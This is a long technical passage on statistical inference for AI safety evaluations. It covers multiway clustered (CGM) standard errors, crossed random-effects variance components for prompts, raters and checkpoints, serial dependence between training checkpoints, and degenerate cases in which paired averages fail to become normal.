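A fixed factor has q = 1, and a random factor with a very large population has q near 0. If a company runs eight checkpoints and tests four chosen at random, q is 0.5. In the running example, the standard error for the average effect on all eight is then about 2.9 points, compared with 2.3 if checkpoints are treated as fixed and 3.4 if they are treated as random.

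q cannot be estimated from the scores. Abadie and colleagues explain that the sample shows how much effects differ between clusters but not how many clusters were left out, so that information has to come from outside the sample. Calculating standard errors with and without clustering and keeping the larger one therefore does not replace stating the population.

Xu and Yap (2024), in *Clustering with Potential Multidimensionality*, extend the design-based view to several factors. They find that two-way clustering is justified when there is cluster sampling on both factors, cluster assignment on both, or cluster sampling on one and cluster assignment on the other. One-way clustered variances are conservative in this framework, but the CGM variance can be too small because it subtracts the overlap. The CGM variance is also conservative if the relevant terms correlate positively within clusters,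 which Xu and Yap consider reasonable in most applications. Omitting the subtraction is always safe in large samples, but their simulations show that it is often needlessly conservative.

### Inference-time interventions and training methods

System prompts, filters and scaffolds are applied after the model is trained. In the running example, every cluster contributes equally to the treated and control conditions, so treatment is not assigned by cluster. Only sampling can then justify clustering. The evaluator can therefore choose the factors from the claim, clustering on those it defines as random and leaving out those it defines as fixed.

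The extra variance from cluster sampling depends only on how much the *effect* differs between clusters. One checkpoint may be far more harmful than another, but if the filter reduces harm by four points on both, the choice of checkpoint adds no uncertainty to the estimated effect.

A training method is different because each checkpoint belongs to only one arm, either the new method or the control. This is cluster assignment, with the training run as the unit. Each run has its own random seed and data order, which has much the same effect as assigning runs at random, even though nobody shuffles finished checkpoints between the arms.

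The difference between the arms now includes the whole difference in harm between runs, which no longer cancels. The most seed-sensitive model that Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned had harm scores from 0.73 to 0.82 over five seeds, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.04. With four runs in each arm, that alone contributes

√(0.04²/4 + 0.04²/4) = 0.028

or 2.8 points, before any uncertainty from prompts or raters. More prompts would not reduce it.

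Treating the checkpoints as fixed doesn't solve this problem, because the result then applies only to the checkpoints tested and not to the training method. Finding that these four checkpoints are less harmful than those four may still be useful to someone choosing between them. But with only one run per arm, we can't separate the effect of the training method from random variation between runs.

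A training evaluation that samples prompts and assigns treatment by checkpoint is an example of Xu and Yap's third situation, so both prompts and checkpoints belong in the correction. Xu and Yap note one exception, which is that clustering a simple difference in means on the unit of assignment is enough if the treatment effect is the same for every observation. Safety training rarely works equally well on every prompt, so evaluators should seldom rely on this exception.

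Raters can become units of assignment as well. If four raters score only treated responses and the other four score only control responses, a lenient rater shifts the scores of only one arm. The evaluator then has to cluster on raters, even if the claim is only about these eight raters' judgments. Having every rater score both arms avoids this.

Partial versions of this problem also occur, for example when some raters see mostly treated responses. Abadie and colleagues simulated a similar case using census data on 2.6 million people in 52 clusters, all of them observed, with the share of people treated differing slightly between clusters. Standard errors that ignored the clusters were about a third of the true value, while conventional clustered standard errors were more than seven times the true value. The corrections they propose for this case work only if clusters are large and contain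 both treated and control units.

### When clusters depend on each other

So far, each prompt, rater and checkpoint has counted as a separate draw, but often they are not separate. An evaluator may produce 200 prompts by filling in 20 templates with ten topics each. If the intervention fails on a template because of its wording, it tends to fail on all ten prompts made from that template. Scores for two of these prompts are then correlated even if they share no rater or checkpoint, but CGM with prompts as clusters sets that correlation to zero.

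In the running example, assume that half of the prompt variance belongs to templates. The contribution of prompts to the variance changes from 0.04/200 = 0.0002 to

0.02/20 + 0.02/200 = 0.0011

and the overall standard error rises from 3.4 to 4.6 points. The remedy is to cluster on templates. Because prompts are nested within templates, this also covers the correlation within each prompt.

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, used a bootstrap version of the same idea. They studied how language models learn to complete a sentence that names two people and then repeats one of the names as the giver of something. The model has to supply the other name. To compute intervals, they resampled sentence templates first and then items within each template, so that prompts from one template stayed together. Replacing the output of certain model components improved their stricter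 measure of performance in all four models, but the template-based interval for the improvement excluded zero in only two.

The sensible rule is to cluster at the highest level at which the evaluator sampled or assigned anything, and no higher. Cameron and Miller recommend bigger clusters where possible, until there are too few of them. Abadie and colleagues dispute this advice in the 2017 version of their article, because clusters that are too broad can make intervals needlessly wide even in large samples. Suppose an evaluation uses prompts from six hazard categories in a company's policy. If the claim covers exactly those six, every repetition would include all of them, so the category is a fixed factor, like the states in a national survey. But if the evaluation uses twenty templates to represent the many possible ways of phrasing a request, the templates are a sample.

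Judges from one model family may share training data and therefore give higher scores to the same cautious phrases. If the claim is about judges in general, the family is the cluster, and three judges from one family do not count as three independent judges. If the claim is only about judges from the families tested, family is a fixed factor and each judge can be its own cluster.

Fine-tunes of one base model also share whatever the base learned in pretraining. If a safety method works on ten fine-tunes of a single Llama model, the ten runs can support a claim about that model, with the base treated as fixed and each run as a cluster. For a claim about language models in general, all ten runs form a single cluster, which is too few to estimate a standard error.

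### Checkpoints along one training run

Checkpoints from the same training run depend on each other in a more complicated way. Each starts from the weights of the one before, so neighbours tend to be more alike than distant ones. Economists face this problem in panels of firms observed over many periods, where a boom in one year tends to continue into the next. *Standard Errors for Two-Way Clustering with Serially Correlated Time Effects* (Chiang, Hansen and Sasaki, 2022) shows that this *serial dependence* makes observations correlated even when they share neither a firm nor a period.

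The equivalent in a safety evaluation would be one rater's score for prompt 1 at training step 1,000 and another rater's score for prompt 2 at step 2,000. They share no cluster, so CGM assumes their covariance is zero. But if neighbouring checkpoint errors have correlation r, the covariance is r times the checkpoint variance. The CGM estimator leaves out every such product, and collecting more data doesn't correct this.

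Let the four checkpoints come from one run, with correlation r between neighbours, r² at a distance of two and r³ at a distance of three. The variance of their average error is

(0.0025/4) × [1 + 2(¾r + ½r² + ¼r³)]

For r = 0.75, the bracket is 2.9, and the overall standard error rises from 3.4 to 4.9 points. The CGM estimate falls instead, because similar checkpoints have similar totals. This shrinks the part of the CGM variance that comes from checkpoint errors to an average of about an eighth of its true value.

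Chiang and colleagues measured the loss of coverage in simulated panels of 75 firms and 75 periods. The table shows the share of 95% intervals that contained the true coefficient.

| Correlation between neighbouring periods | CGM | Corrected estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 92.8% | 94.9% |
| 0.50 | 90.3% | 93.7% |
| 0.75 | 85.5% | 90.8% |

Their corrected estimator adds the missing products for nearby periods, giving less weight to periods that are further apart. *Wild Bootstrap Inference with Multiway Clustering and Serially Correlated Time Effects* (Hounyo and Lin, 2024) offers a bootstrap for the same setting. Its random weights for two groups of observations are correlated if the groups share a cluster or are close together in time.

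Neither method works for an evaluation with four checkpoints, because the theory of Chiang and colleagues requires many periods. It also requires the time effects to be *stationary*, meaning that their statistical behaviour doesn't change over time. Training runs can violate this badly, even when they have many checkpoints. Each of the Pythia models that Dahiya and Blondin studied has 154 public checkpoints, but the version with 160 million parameters started near chance (50% accuracy) on their task, fell to 31.7% at step 2,000, and later came close to a perfect score.

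For a claim about a training recipe, it is better to treat the whole run as one cluster. Multiway clustering allows any pattern of correlation within a cluster, so the dependence between neighbouring checkpoints no longer matters, but the 154 checkpoints then count as a single draw. Dahiya and Blondin's evidence that the dip was not an accident of one run came from nine further runs, which varied the seed, the data order or the initial weights. Accuracy fell below chance in all nine.

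## How much variance do prompts, raters and checkpoints contribute, and when is a random-effects model better?

The CGM estimator returns one variance for the whole average. It doesn't show how much of that variance comes from raters and how much from checkpoints, so an evaluator can't use it to predict how much another 200 prompts would reduce the variance. A *crossed random-effects model* estimates each source's contribution separately, but it makes stronger assumptions about the errors.

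### Seven variance components

The full model includes the running example's prompt, rater and checkpoint errors and adds an error for every pair of factors. The odd response that all eight raters read causes a prompt–checkpoint error. A rater who happens to like the way the intervention changes one checkpoint's style causes a rater–checkpoint error. The model treats all these errors as independent draws with mean zero and gives each type its own variance, called a *variance component*.

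With p prompts, r raters and c checkpoints, the variance of the average is

σ²(P)/p + σ²(R)/r + σ²(C)/c + σ²(PR)/pr + σ²(PC)/pc + σ²(RC)/rc + σ²(remainder)/prc

In the variance of the average, each component is divided by its number of independent draws. To show how the pair errors affect that variance, we split the remainder's variance of 0.25 into 0.05 for prompt–rater errors, 0.05 for prompt–checkpoint errors, 0.01 for rater–checkpoint errors and 0.14 for the rest. The last three columns give contributions to the variance of the average, in squared points, with eight raters throughout.

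| Component | Variance | Divided by | 200 prompts, 4 checkpoints | 2,000 prompts, 4 checkpoints | 200 prompts, 8 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.04 | p | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Rater | 0.0025 | r | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Checkpoint | 0.0025 | c | 6.3 | 6.3 | 3.1 |
| Prompt–rater | 0.05 | pr | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Prompt–checkpoint | 0.05 | pc | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Rater–checkpoint | 0.01 | rc | 3.1 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
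| Remainder | 0.14 | prc | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Total | 0.295 | | 15.7 | 12.8 | 10.5 |
| Standard error (points) | | | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.2 |

Adding prompts shrinks only the four components that involve prompts. The rater, checkpoint and rater–checkpoint components do not change, so even unlimited prompts would leave a standard error of 3.5 points. Adding four checkpoints lowers the standard error more than adding 1,800 prompts does, and needs a fifth as many scores. The pair errors also matter more than one would expect from the raw data. A single difference still has a variance of 0.295, but the standard error has risen from 3.4 to 4.0 points, almost entirely because of the small rater–checkpoint component.

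Psychologists call this approach *generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972. A *G-study* estimates the variance components from crossed data. A *D-study* then applies the formula to different numbers of prompts, raters and checkpoints, as in the last two columns.

The theory also has a reliability coefficient, G, which is the variance between the things being compared divided by that variance plus the error variance that could change their order. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, illustrates it with simulated ratings of 120 texts by three judge models, each using four wordings of the same instructions. Repeated runs of one judge with one wording agreed closely (a median reliability of 0.93), but G for a single rating was only 0.74. Running the same judge five times raised it to 0.78, while four ratings spread over two judges and two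 wordings gave 0.88. Rerunning one judge averages out only that judge's run-to-run noise, and this holds for real judges as well as simulated ones.

### Estimating the components

The classical method is analysis of variance. Take the earlier table with three prompts and two raters, where the deviations from the overall average were 3 and 1 for the first prompt, 1 and −1 for the second, and −1 and −3 for the third. The prompt averages are 2, 0 and −2, and the rater averages are 1 and −1. A *mean square* is a sum of squares divided by the number of deviations that are free to vary:

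- prompts: 2 × (4 + 0 + 4)/2 = 8
- raters: 3 × (1 + 1)/1 = 6
- remainder: 0, because every entry is exactly its prompt average plus its rater average

Each prompt has two scores, so the prompt mean square equals, on average, the remainder's variance plus twice the prompt component. The prompt component is therefore (8 − 0)/2 = 4, and the rater component is (6 − 0)/3 = 2. The variance of the average is 4/3 + 2/2 = 2.33, which gives a standard error of 1.53, compared with 1.26 from the CGM estimator with its small-sample factors.

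Both methods start from (8 + 6)/6 and differ here only in what they subtract. The random-effects calculation subtracts a sixth of the remainder's mean square, which is zero, while the CGM estimator subtracts a sixth of the mean square of all the scores, which still includes the differences between prompts and between raters. In the original running example, the CGM estimate therefore averaged 9.7 squared points, below the true value of 11.8, which the random-effects calculation matches on average.

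Estimated variance components can also be negative. In the two-by-two table that gave a CGM variance of −0.25, the prompt and rater components are both −2. Analysts usually set such values to zero. Here that leaves a variance of 1 for the average, so they can at least compute a standard error.

Most software now uses *restricted maximum likelihood* (REML), which finds the non-negative variance components that best fit the data after allowing for the estimated average. In Kishore's balanced data, its estimates matched those from the analysis of variance to three decimals. REML also handles missing ratings, and deleting 3% of the ratings at random changed no component by more than 0.001.

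### How much comes from raters?

When the raters are judge models, they often contribute most of the variance. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, analysed 141 responses that four models gave to 36 prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Three judges scored each response under several wordings of their instructions. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average safety score, disagreements between judges about particular responses for 16.7%, and differences in how the wording affected each judge for 12.4%. Differences between responses within a hazard category contributed 20.8%. The three judge terms together still made up 68% to 83% of the variance when Messing left out any one judge, so no single judge was responsible.

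The usual standard error, from one judge and one wording, was 53% to 70% too small across this application and another on political ideology, so the correct one was two to three times as large. The problem gets worse with more data. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of model responses, 95% intervals from a single judge and wording contained the panel's average reasonably often with 100 matches, but only 78% of the time with 2,000.

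Messing then projected the standard error under other designs. Compared with 141 responses scored once by one judge, three judges with three wordings each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using all five wordings, three judges and eight repetitions would cost 120 times as much as the original design and cut the standard error by only about another 5%. At the original budget, scoring fewer responses with more judges would cut it by 9%.

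The 141 items come from 36 prompts, but the model treats each response as a separate item. If responses to the same prompt tend to be similarly hard to judge, the model underestimates the prompts' share of the variance and overestimates the judges' share. The intervals include the uncertainty of generalizing to new judges, so for a claim about this panel alone they are too wide and contain the true value 99% to 100% of the time.

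The pattern reverses when no judge is involved. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with an answer key, Messing attributed about 80% of the variance to the questions, so adding questions improves precision the most there.

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, found that judges contributed an even larger share of the variance. Five models answered 80 questions from MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark scored from 1 to 10, and the same five models judged all the answers. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the variance was 0.39 between questions and 0.43 between judges. With one judge and one answer per question, the questions contribute 0.39/80 = 0.005 to the variance of the average, but the judge contributes the full 0.43. Adding questions would therefore leave the standard error at about 0.65 points. The judge's share of the variance of the average exceeded 94% for all five models, on both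 MT-Bench and MindEval, a benchmark of simulated therapy sessions.

A judge's general leniency cancels when one condition's score is subtracted from another's, but any difference in how the judge treats the two conditions remains. This difference can also be large. In the scores that Zhu and colleagues report, the gap between Gemini 3 Flash and the much weaker Qwen 2.5 7B was 2.7 points with Gemini as the judge and zero with Qwen as the judge. This is an extreme case, because a new system prompt should change responses less than replacing the model does.

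*CyclicJudge* proposes a method of the same name, which rotates the judges so that each scores an equal share of the answers. Each judge's average leniency relative to the panel then cancels out, with no more judgments than a single judge would make. With five judgments per question, the wrong model came first in 51% of repetitions with a single random judge, 27% with all five judges scoring one answer, and 20% with rotation. The gain applies to the average of this particular panel. Rotation doesn't remove a bias that all five judges share or show how a sixth judge would score.

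Studies differ on how much the wording of a judge's instructions matters. Its general effect accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance in Messing, but Zhang found that even superficial rewording could move a model's harm rate by up to 20.1 points. The results differ partly because Zhang used only one judge for those comparisons, so any reaction peculiar to that judge counts as an effect of the wording. Messing assigns such reactions to the judge-by-wording interaction, which accounted for 12.4% of the variance. Zhang's figure is also the largest swing for any model, not an average. Sensitivity varied widely by topic, from 39.6 points for copyright to none for harassment.

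Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, crossed the prompt sets of five harm benchmarks with the five scoring procedures and applied all 25 combinations to 13 open models. The rate of unsafe responses had a median standard deviation of 0.155 when the scorer changed and 0.099 when the prompt set changed. The scorer had the larger effect for only eight of the 13 models (p = 0.05), and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive. A "scorer" here also includes the rubric and the threshold for harm, so we should expect a standard deviation below 0.155 from changing raters who follow the same rubric. Middle-ranked models changed rank the most, and one finance model moved across nine rank positions depending on the combination.

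Human raters cause the same problem. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, resampled the crossed part of DICES in two ways. One kept each sampled rater across all conversations, as a crossed design requires, and the other drew new raters for every conversation. They compared two simulated models, one of which had 30% of its ratings randomly altered. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for the difference in accuracy was 0.045 when raters stayed the same and 0.019 when they did not. In a collection of online comments where the same people rated batches of 20, keeping the batches together raised the number of ratings needed for significance from 500 to 2,500. The factor of five is rough because Pandita and colleagues tested only a few sample sizes.

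### How much comes from checkpoints?

Few studies measure how much variance checkpoints contribute, and most of those use small models. The largest is *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026). They ran pretraining three times on each of 25 data recipes, then gave each resulting model the same safety training with two different seeds. This produced 150 one-billion-parameter models, each of which answered more than 3,200 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

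| Source of variance in a model's average non-refusal rate | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Pretraining run | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Seed of the safety training | 19% | 11% to 37% |

About half of the variance between models therefore came from the randomness of training. Estimating a recipe's average from a single model gave a standard error of 3.44 points. Using three pretraining runs lowered this to 1.99 points, or 3.44/√3, as the formula predicts. With one model per recipe, the difference between two recipes would have a standard error of √2 × 3.44 = 4.9 points, despite the thousands of prompts. Chang and colleagues also found a prompt–checkpoint component of variance. Non-refusal rates on individual prompts correlated at 0.984 between models from the same pretraining run but at 0.811 between models from different runs on the same data.

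The other measurements rest on fewer seeds. Fraser and colleagues used five per setting and found a spread of up to nine points. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds for each of three ways to fine-tune an eight-billion-parameter model. The largest difference between seeds was 2.3 points for harmful responses and 8.0 points for refusals of harmless requests. With only two seeds, one can detect a variance component but hardly estimate its size.

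Randomness in generation is a separate source of variance. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested four models on 876 harmful prompts with 20 combinations of temperature and sampling seed, and the decision to refuse changed at least once on 18% to 28% of the prompts. Because each response has its own sampling noise, this noise averages out over many prompts, unlike an error specific to the checkpoint.

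These studies measure differences in the level of harm, but for a system prompt or scaffold, only differences in its *effect* matter. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) provides some evidence on these, from tests of six leading models with and without three scaffolds on four safety benchmarks. One scaffold, which splits a task into parts and merges the answers, lowered measured safety by 7.3 points on average. On the same sycophancy questions, however, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

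The choice of scaffold and the interaction of model and scaffold each explained only 0.5% of the variance in Gringras's data. These are shares of the variance of single scores, which is mostly noise that averages out, so a source with a small share can still contribute much of the variance of the average. In the running example, checkpoints account for less than 1% of the variance of a single difference but 40% of the variance of the average in the table above. Messing's percentages are already shares of the variance of the average.

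### What each method assumes

The random-effects model requires every pair of scores that shares the same factors to have the same correlation, and that correlation can't be negative. The CGM estimator imposes neither restriction.

For a plain average from a complete, balanced design, the restriction matters little. Even if some raters are more erratic than others, the rater mean square still gives the right variance on average. The assumptions matter more when scores are missing or the model includes explanatory variables. In the simulations by Cameron, Gelbach and Miller, the random-effects model lost its advantage once the noise depended on the explanatory variables. *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data* (2013) reports a similar trade-off for data on pairs of units, such as countries. A two-way random-effects model was more efficient when it was correct. When the analysis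 fitted a straight line to slightly curved data, the random-effects standard errors became substantially too small, while the cluster-robust ones remained valid in large samples.

A more common mistake in evaluations is to leave out the variance component that matters. Suppose an analyst fits the model to the scores instead of the differences, with the intervention as an explanatory variable. A *random intercept* for checkpoints lets some checkpoints be more harmful than others but assumes that the intervention works equally well on all of them. Letting the effect vary requires a *random slope*. In the running example, a model with random intercepts for every factor and combination, but no slopes, would give a standard error of 0.7 points, the same as if all 6,400 differences were independent. The CGM estimator doesn't require the analyst to specify slopes, because it uses whatever correlation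 the residuals contain. Fitting the random-effects model to the differences also avoids the mistake.

### Rare harms and few levels

Random-effects models can also be hard to fit. If only 1% of responses are harmful, most prompts have no harmful responses, and the data contain little information about how prompts or checkpoints vary. The software may then estimate a variance component as exactly zero, which is called a *singular fit*. *Increased risk of type I errors for detecting heterogeneity of treatment effects* (2024), on medical trials that randomize whole clusters, examines singular fits when variance components are small or clusters are few. It considers either keeping the estimates or refitting a simpler model.

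An estimate of zero is weak evidence that a variance component is absent. With the components in the first table and normally distributed errors, the estimate for checkpoints would be zero or negative in about a quarter of evaluations. In those evaluations, the standard error would omit the largest contribution. A simpler model that drops checkpoints would omit it too.

Complex models may also fail to converge. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) fitted a logistic model with a random intercept for each of 139 tasks to about 6,000 attempts by AI agents. The versions that let scaffold effects differ between AI models failed the software's strict convergence test but were judged close enough to use. Gringras had preregistered a random-effects model but replaced it with a logistic regression clustered on test cases. That regression is easier to fit, but its intervals treat the six AI models as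 fixed.

Four checkpoints are too few for either method to support strong conclusions about checkpoints in general. With normal errors, a 95% interval for a variance estimated from four draws runs from about 0.3 to 14 times the estimate. In Kishore's simulation, the variance component for three judge models was 0.077, with an interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Using real safety data from five models, Gringras estimated G for an overall safety score at 0.251, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.879, so the score could be anything from useless to very reliable.

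With few levels, the random-effects model has one advantage, because it can use a variance component estimated elsewhere. An evaluator with one training run per arm could take the standard deviation of 3.44 points from Chang and colleagues as a provisional value and report a standard error of at least 4.9 points for the difference between arms. This assumes that the new models vary as much as those small ones did, which is a guess, but a better one than assuming no variation between runs.

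### Which to use

When prompts are the only random factor and there are 200 of them, ordinary clustering on prompts is enough and a random-effects model adds little. The CGM estimator is the better default when every random factor has at least about 25 clusters, especially with explanatory variables, unequal numbers of scores or rare harms. The random-effects model is better for planning, because only it can predict the standard error of a design that hasn't been run. It is also better for a balanced design with few raters or checkpoints, provided the analyst fits it to differences or includes random slopes, and treats the resulting interval as approximate.

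With several random factors and a moderate number of clusters, evaluators should report both the CGM and the random-effects standard errors. If the CGM standard error is much larger, the random-effects model is probably missing a random slope or a factor. If it is much smaller, the likely cause is too few clusters. For binary harm labels, evaluators should compare the two methods on differences in the rate of harm, because the random-effects model's logistic coefficients describe effects within clusters rather than across the population.

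## What dependence is left after pairing, and does the theory still hold?

Pairing each treated score with its control score removes much of the variation in raw harm scores. But the theory behind the CGM estimator needs some prompts, raters or checkpoints to differ on average, and pairing can remove those differences too.

### What cancels

A raw score depends on the condition (intervention or control), the prompt, the rater and the checkpoint. Write I, P, R and C for their main effects, so that P is the prompt's difficulty, R the rater's severity and C the checkpoint's baseline harmfulness. Letters written together stand for interactions. For example, PR is one rater's particular reaction to one prompt, and IP is how far the condition's effect on one prompt departs from its average effect. The score is then

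mean + I + P + R + C + PR + PC + RC + PRC + IP + IR + IC + IPR + IPC + IRC + noise

Every term without an I has the same value in both conditions, so it disappears when we subtract the control. Writing Δ for the treated value minus the control value, we get

difference = ΔI + ΔIP + ΔIR + ΔIC + ΔIPR + ΔIPC + ΔIRC + Δnoise

ΔI is the true effect, and ΔIP, ΔIR and ΔIC are the running example's prompt, rater and checkpoint errors. The variances of the seven terms after ΔI are the seven variance components of the random-effects model, so the earlier formula for the variance of the average applies and gives a standard error of 4.0 points. If the two conditions had used separate prompts, raters and checkpoints, the standard error would have been roughly 9 points, assuming standard deviations of 0.30 for difficulty, 0.10 for severity and 0.08 for baseline harmfulness.

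The randomness of generation does not cancel, because the model writes a new response under each condition. It belongs to ΔIPC, the prompt–checkpoint error.

A rater's severity cancels only if it adds the same amount to both scores. Suppose harm falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and one rater reports these values while another reports half of each. The first rater's scores fall by 0.4 and the second's by 0.2, so the difference in severity remains in the paired differences as a rater error. Prompt difficulty can remain in a similar way, because an intervention can't reduce harm on a prompt that already scores zero.

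### How much noise is left?

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the noise that remains after pairing, using more than 100,000 pairs of models on tests with right and wrong answers. Wang separates *data noise*, which comes from the choice of questions, from *prediction noise*, which comes from the randomness of a model's answers to a given question. Their variances add up to the total variance. In a paired comparison, data noise reflects how much the expected difference between the models varies from question to question.

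The total paired variance was usually about accuracy × (1 − accuracy), which is the variance of a single answer and half of what two separate sets of questions would give. Wang explains this with a model in which half of a single answer's variance comes from question difficulty and half from random generation. When two similar models answer the same questions, the variance from difficulty cancels and the variance from generation counts twice.

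Prediction noise was therefore usually the larger part of what remained. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise. It was about a sixth for two training runs that started from the same checkpoint and were tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2, but total noise was similar at both temperatures.

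Averaging several answers to each question reduces prediction noise. On the 164 programming problems of HumanEval, Wang puts the smallest statistically significant difference between two typical models at 11 percentage points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging.

A safety evaluation with several raters and checkpoints would gain less. In the running example, the prompt–checkpoint component, which includes the generation noise, contributes only 0.6 of the 15.7 squared points of variance. Wang's data have no raters, and the analysis does not correct for clustering. On one question-answering test, Wang found that pairs of models that differed only in training seed were significantly different more often than chance would explain.

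### What the theory requires

Cameron, Gelbach and Miller supported their estimator with simulations but gave no formal proof that it works. Proofs came later, starting with *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (Davezies, D'Haultfœuille and Guyonvarch, 2018) and *Wild Bootstrap and Asymptotic Inference with Multiway Clustering* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2020).

Take one checkpoint and arrange the differences in a table with a row for each prompt and a column for each rater. The theory treats this table as part of an infinite one and makes two assumptions:

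- The table is *separately exchangeable*: reordering the rows, or reordering the columns, does not change its probability distribution. The labels "prompt 17" and "rater 3" therefore carry no information.
- Entries that share neither a row nor a column are independent.

Both conditions hold if the evaluator draws prompts and raters at random from large pools. Successive checkpoints of a training run violate the first condition, because their order matters.

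A theorem by Aldous and Hoover shows that every table of this kind behaves as if each entry were a function of three independent random quantities, one for the row, one for the column and one for the cell. Menzel (2016), in *Bootstrap with Clustering in Two or More Dimensions*, uses this to split any entry into

mean + a + g + v + e

The row part, a, is how far the prompt's expected value over all possible raters lies from the overall mean. The column part, g, is the same for the rater over all possible prompts. The interaction, v, is what else we could predict from knowing both the prompt and the rater, and e is independent noise. The four parts are uncorrelated, so the average of a table with p prompts and r raters has variance

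σ²(a)/p + σ²(g)/r + [σ²(v) + σ²(e)]/pr

If a or g has positive variance, its contribution shrinks more slowly than the last term and eventually dominates. The average then behaves like a sum of averages of independent draws, so it is approximately normal in large samples. For two factors, MacKinnon and colleagues prove that the CGM variance is also consistent, meaning it approaches the true variance as both numbers of clusters grow. Precision depends on the smaller number of clusters, however many scores there are. Davezies and colleagues prove consistency for any number of factors.

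Davezies, D'Haultfœuille and Guyonvarch (2019), in *Empirical Process Results for Exchangeable Arrays*, also allow the numbers of clusters to grow at different rates, and show that only the slowest-growing factors then affect the limit. The running example is still far from that limit. Its prompt, rater and checkpoint components make up 11.4 of the 15.7 squared points, so the interactions, which are negligible in the limit, still contribute more than a quarter of the total.

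The CGM estimator also works if a, g and v are all zero, because the average is then an average of independent noise. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that in the *degenerate* cases between these, the average may not be normally distributed even in large samples. These cases arise when the row and column averages don't vary but the interaction does.

### An average that never becomes normal

Menzel gives a simple example of the degenerate case:

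difference = αγ + ε

Each prompt has its own α, each rater has its own γ, and ε is independent noise, all with mean zero. If we average the difference for one prompt over all possible raters, γ averages to zero, so every prompt has the same expected difference. Averaging over prompts gives the same result for raters, so a and g are zero and the product αγ is pure interaction.

Two scores for the same prompt are uncorrelated, because their covariance has the mean of γ as a factor, which is zero. They are still dependent, since a prompt with a large α gives large positive or negative differences with every rater. With clustering on only one factor, this dependence wouldn't matter, because the scores would still be averaged over independent clusters.

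With two factors it does matter. The average of all the products is the average α times the average γ. Each of these is approximately normal, but their product is not. Multiplying the overall average by √(pr) to keep its spread constant gives, in large samples,

σ(α)σ(γ)Z₁Z₂ + σ(ε)Z₃

where Z₁, Z₂ and Z₃ are independent standard normal variables. The product Z₁Z₂ is usually close to zero but has heavy tails. It lies more than 1.96 standard deviations from zero 6.5% of the time, which is not much above the 5% for a normal variable. But it exceeds 3.29 standard deviations 1.4% of the time instead of 0.1%, so very small p-values are the least reliable.

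The estimated variance causes more trouble. Without noise, the CGM formula gives, in large samples, the true variance multiplied by

Z₁² + Z₂² − 1

This multiplier equals 1 on average, but it doesn't converge to 1 as we add prompts and raters. It is negative in 39% of evaluations. If the noise has the same variance as the product, the estimate stays positive but is sometimes far too small, and a test at the 5% level has a false positive rate of about 12%.

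Menzel proves that no method can estimate the distribution of the average with *uniform consistency*, where a single sample size is large enough for every data-generating process. The obstacle is estimating the row and column variances. The influence of the row part depends on how large r × σ²(a) is compared with the other variances. When the interaction is present, no estimator of σ²(a) can have an error that shrinks faster than 1/r. The error in r × σ²(a) therefore never shrinks, and we can't tell whether the row part is absent or as important as the interaction. More raters don't help, because a smaller σ²(a) would then cause the same ambiguity.

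Menzel's own bootstrap has a weaker guarantee. It becomes accurate for any fixed process as the sample grows, but the sample size it needs depends on the process and can be arbitrarily large. *Two-way Clustering Robust Variance Estimator in Quantile Regression Models* (2026) proves a similar impossibility result for quantiles, so reporting the median effect instead of the average does not avoid the problem.

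Hounyo and Lin (2026), in *Bootstrap Inference under General Two-way Clustering*, divide all two-way designs into five cases and construct a bootstrap that is uniformly valid in four of them. In the fifth, the interaction matters and the row or column part is of comparable size. They prove that a method valid in the other four cases cannot be guaranteed to be conservative in the fifth.

### How pairing can lead there

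Raw harm scores are very unlikely to be degenerate, because some prompts are harder than others and some raters are stricter. Subtracting the control removes both sources of variation.

Suppose an intervention changes how much each response hedges. Let α be the change in hedging on a prompt, which is positive for some prompts and negative for others. Let γ describe the rater's taste: some raters consider hedged answers more responsible and lower their harm scores, while others find them evasive and raise them. The effect then depends on the particular combination of prompt and rater, as in Menzel's example. (The two-by-two table that produced a negative variance earlier is a miniature version, in which α and γ are each 1 or −1.)

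For the degenerate case, both averages have to be close to zero. If the intervention adds hedging on the whole, raters who dislike hedging give it worse scores on average, so the rater part is positive and the average is again approximately normal. With many prompts, even a slight tendency is enough. The rater part's contribution to the variance, divided by that of the interaction, is

p × (mean of α / standard deviation of α)²

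With 200 prompts, a mean of only 0.1 standard deviations makes this ratio 2. An intervention can also have no overall effect when only one of the two means is zero, so a true null hypothesis doesn't imply degeneracy. Degeneracy is more likely in comparisons between near-equivalent interventions, such as two wordings of one system prompt, each of which leads to more hedging on some prompts and less on others.

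Generation noise helps keep the row part above zero. If one treated response happens to be unusually harmful, all eight raters see it and most will raise their scores, so in a table of prompts and raters this noise counts as variation between prompts. Generating a fresh response for every rater would remove this protection, although it would make the estimate more precise.

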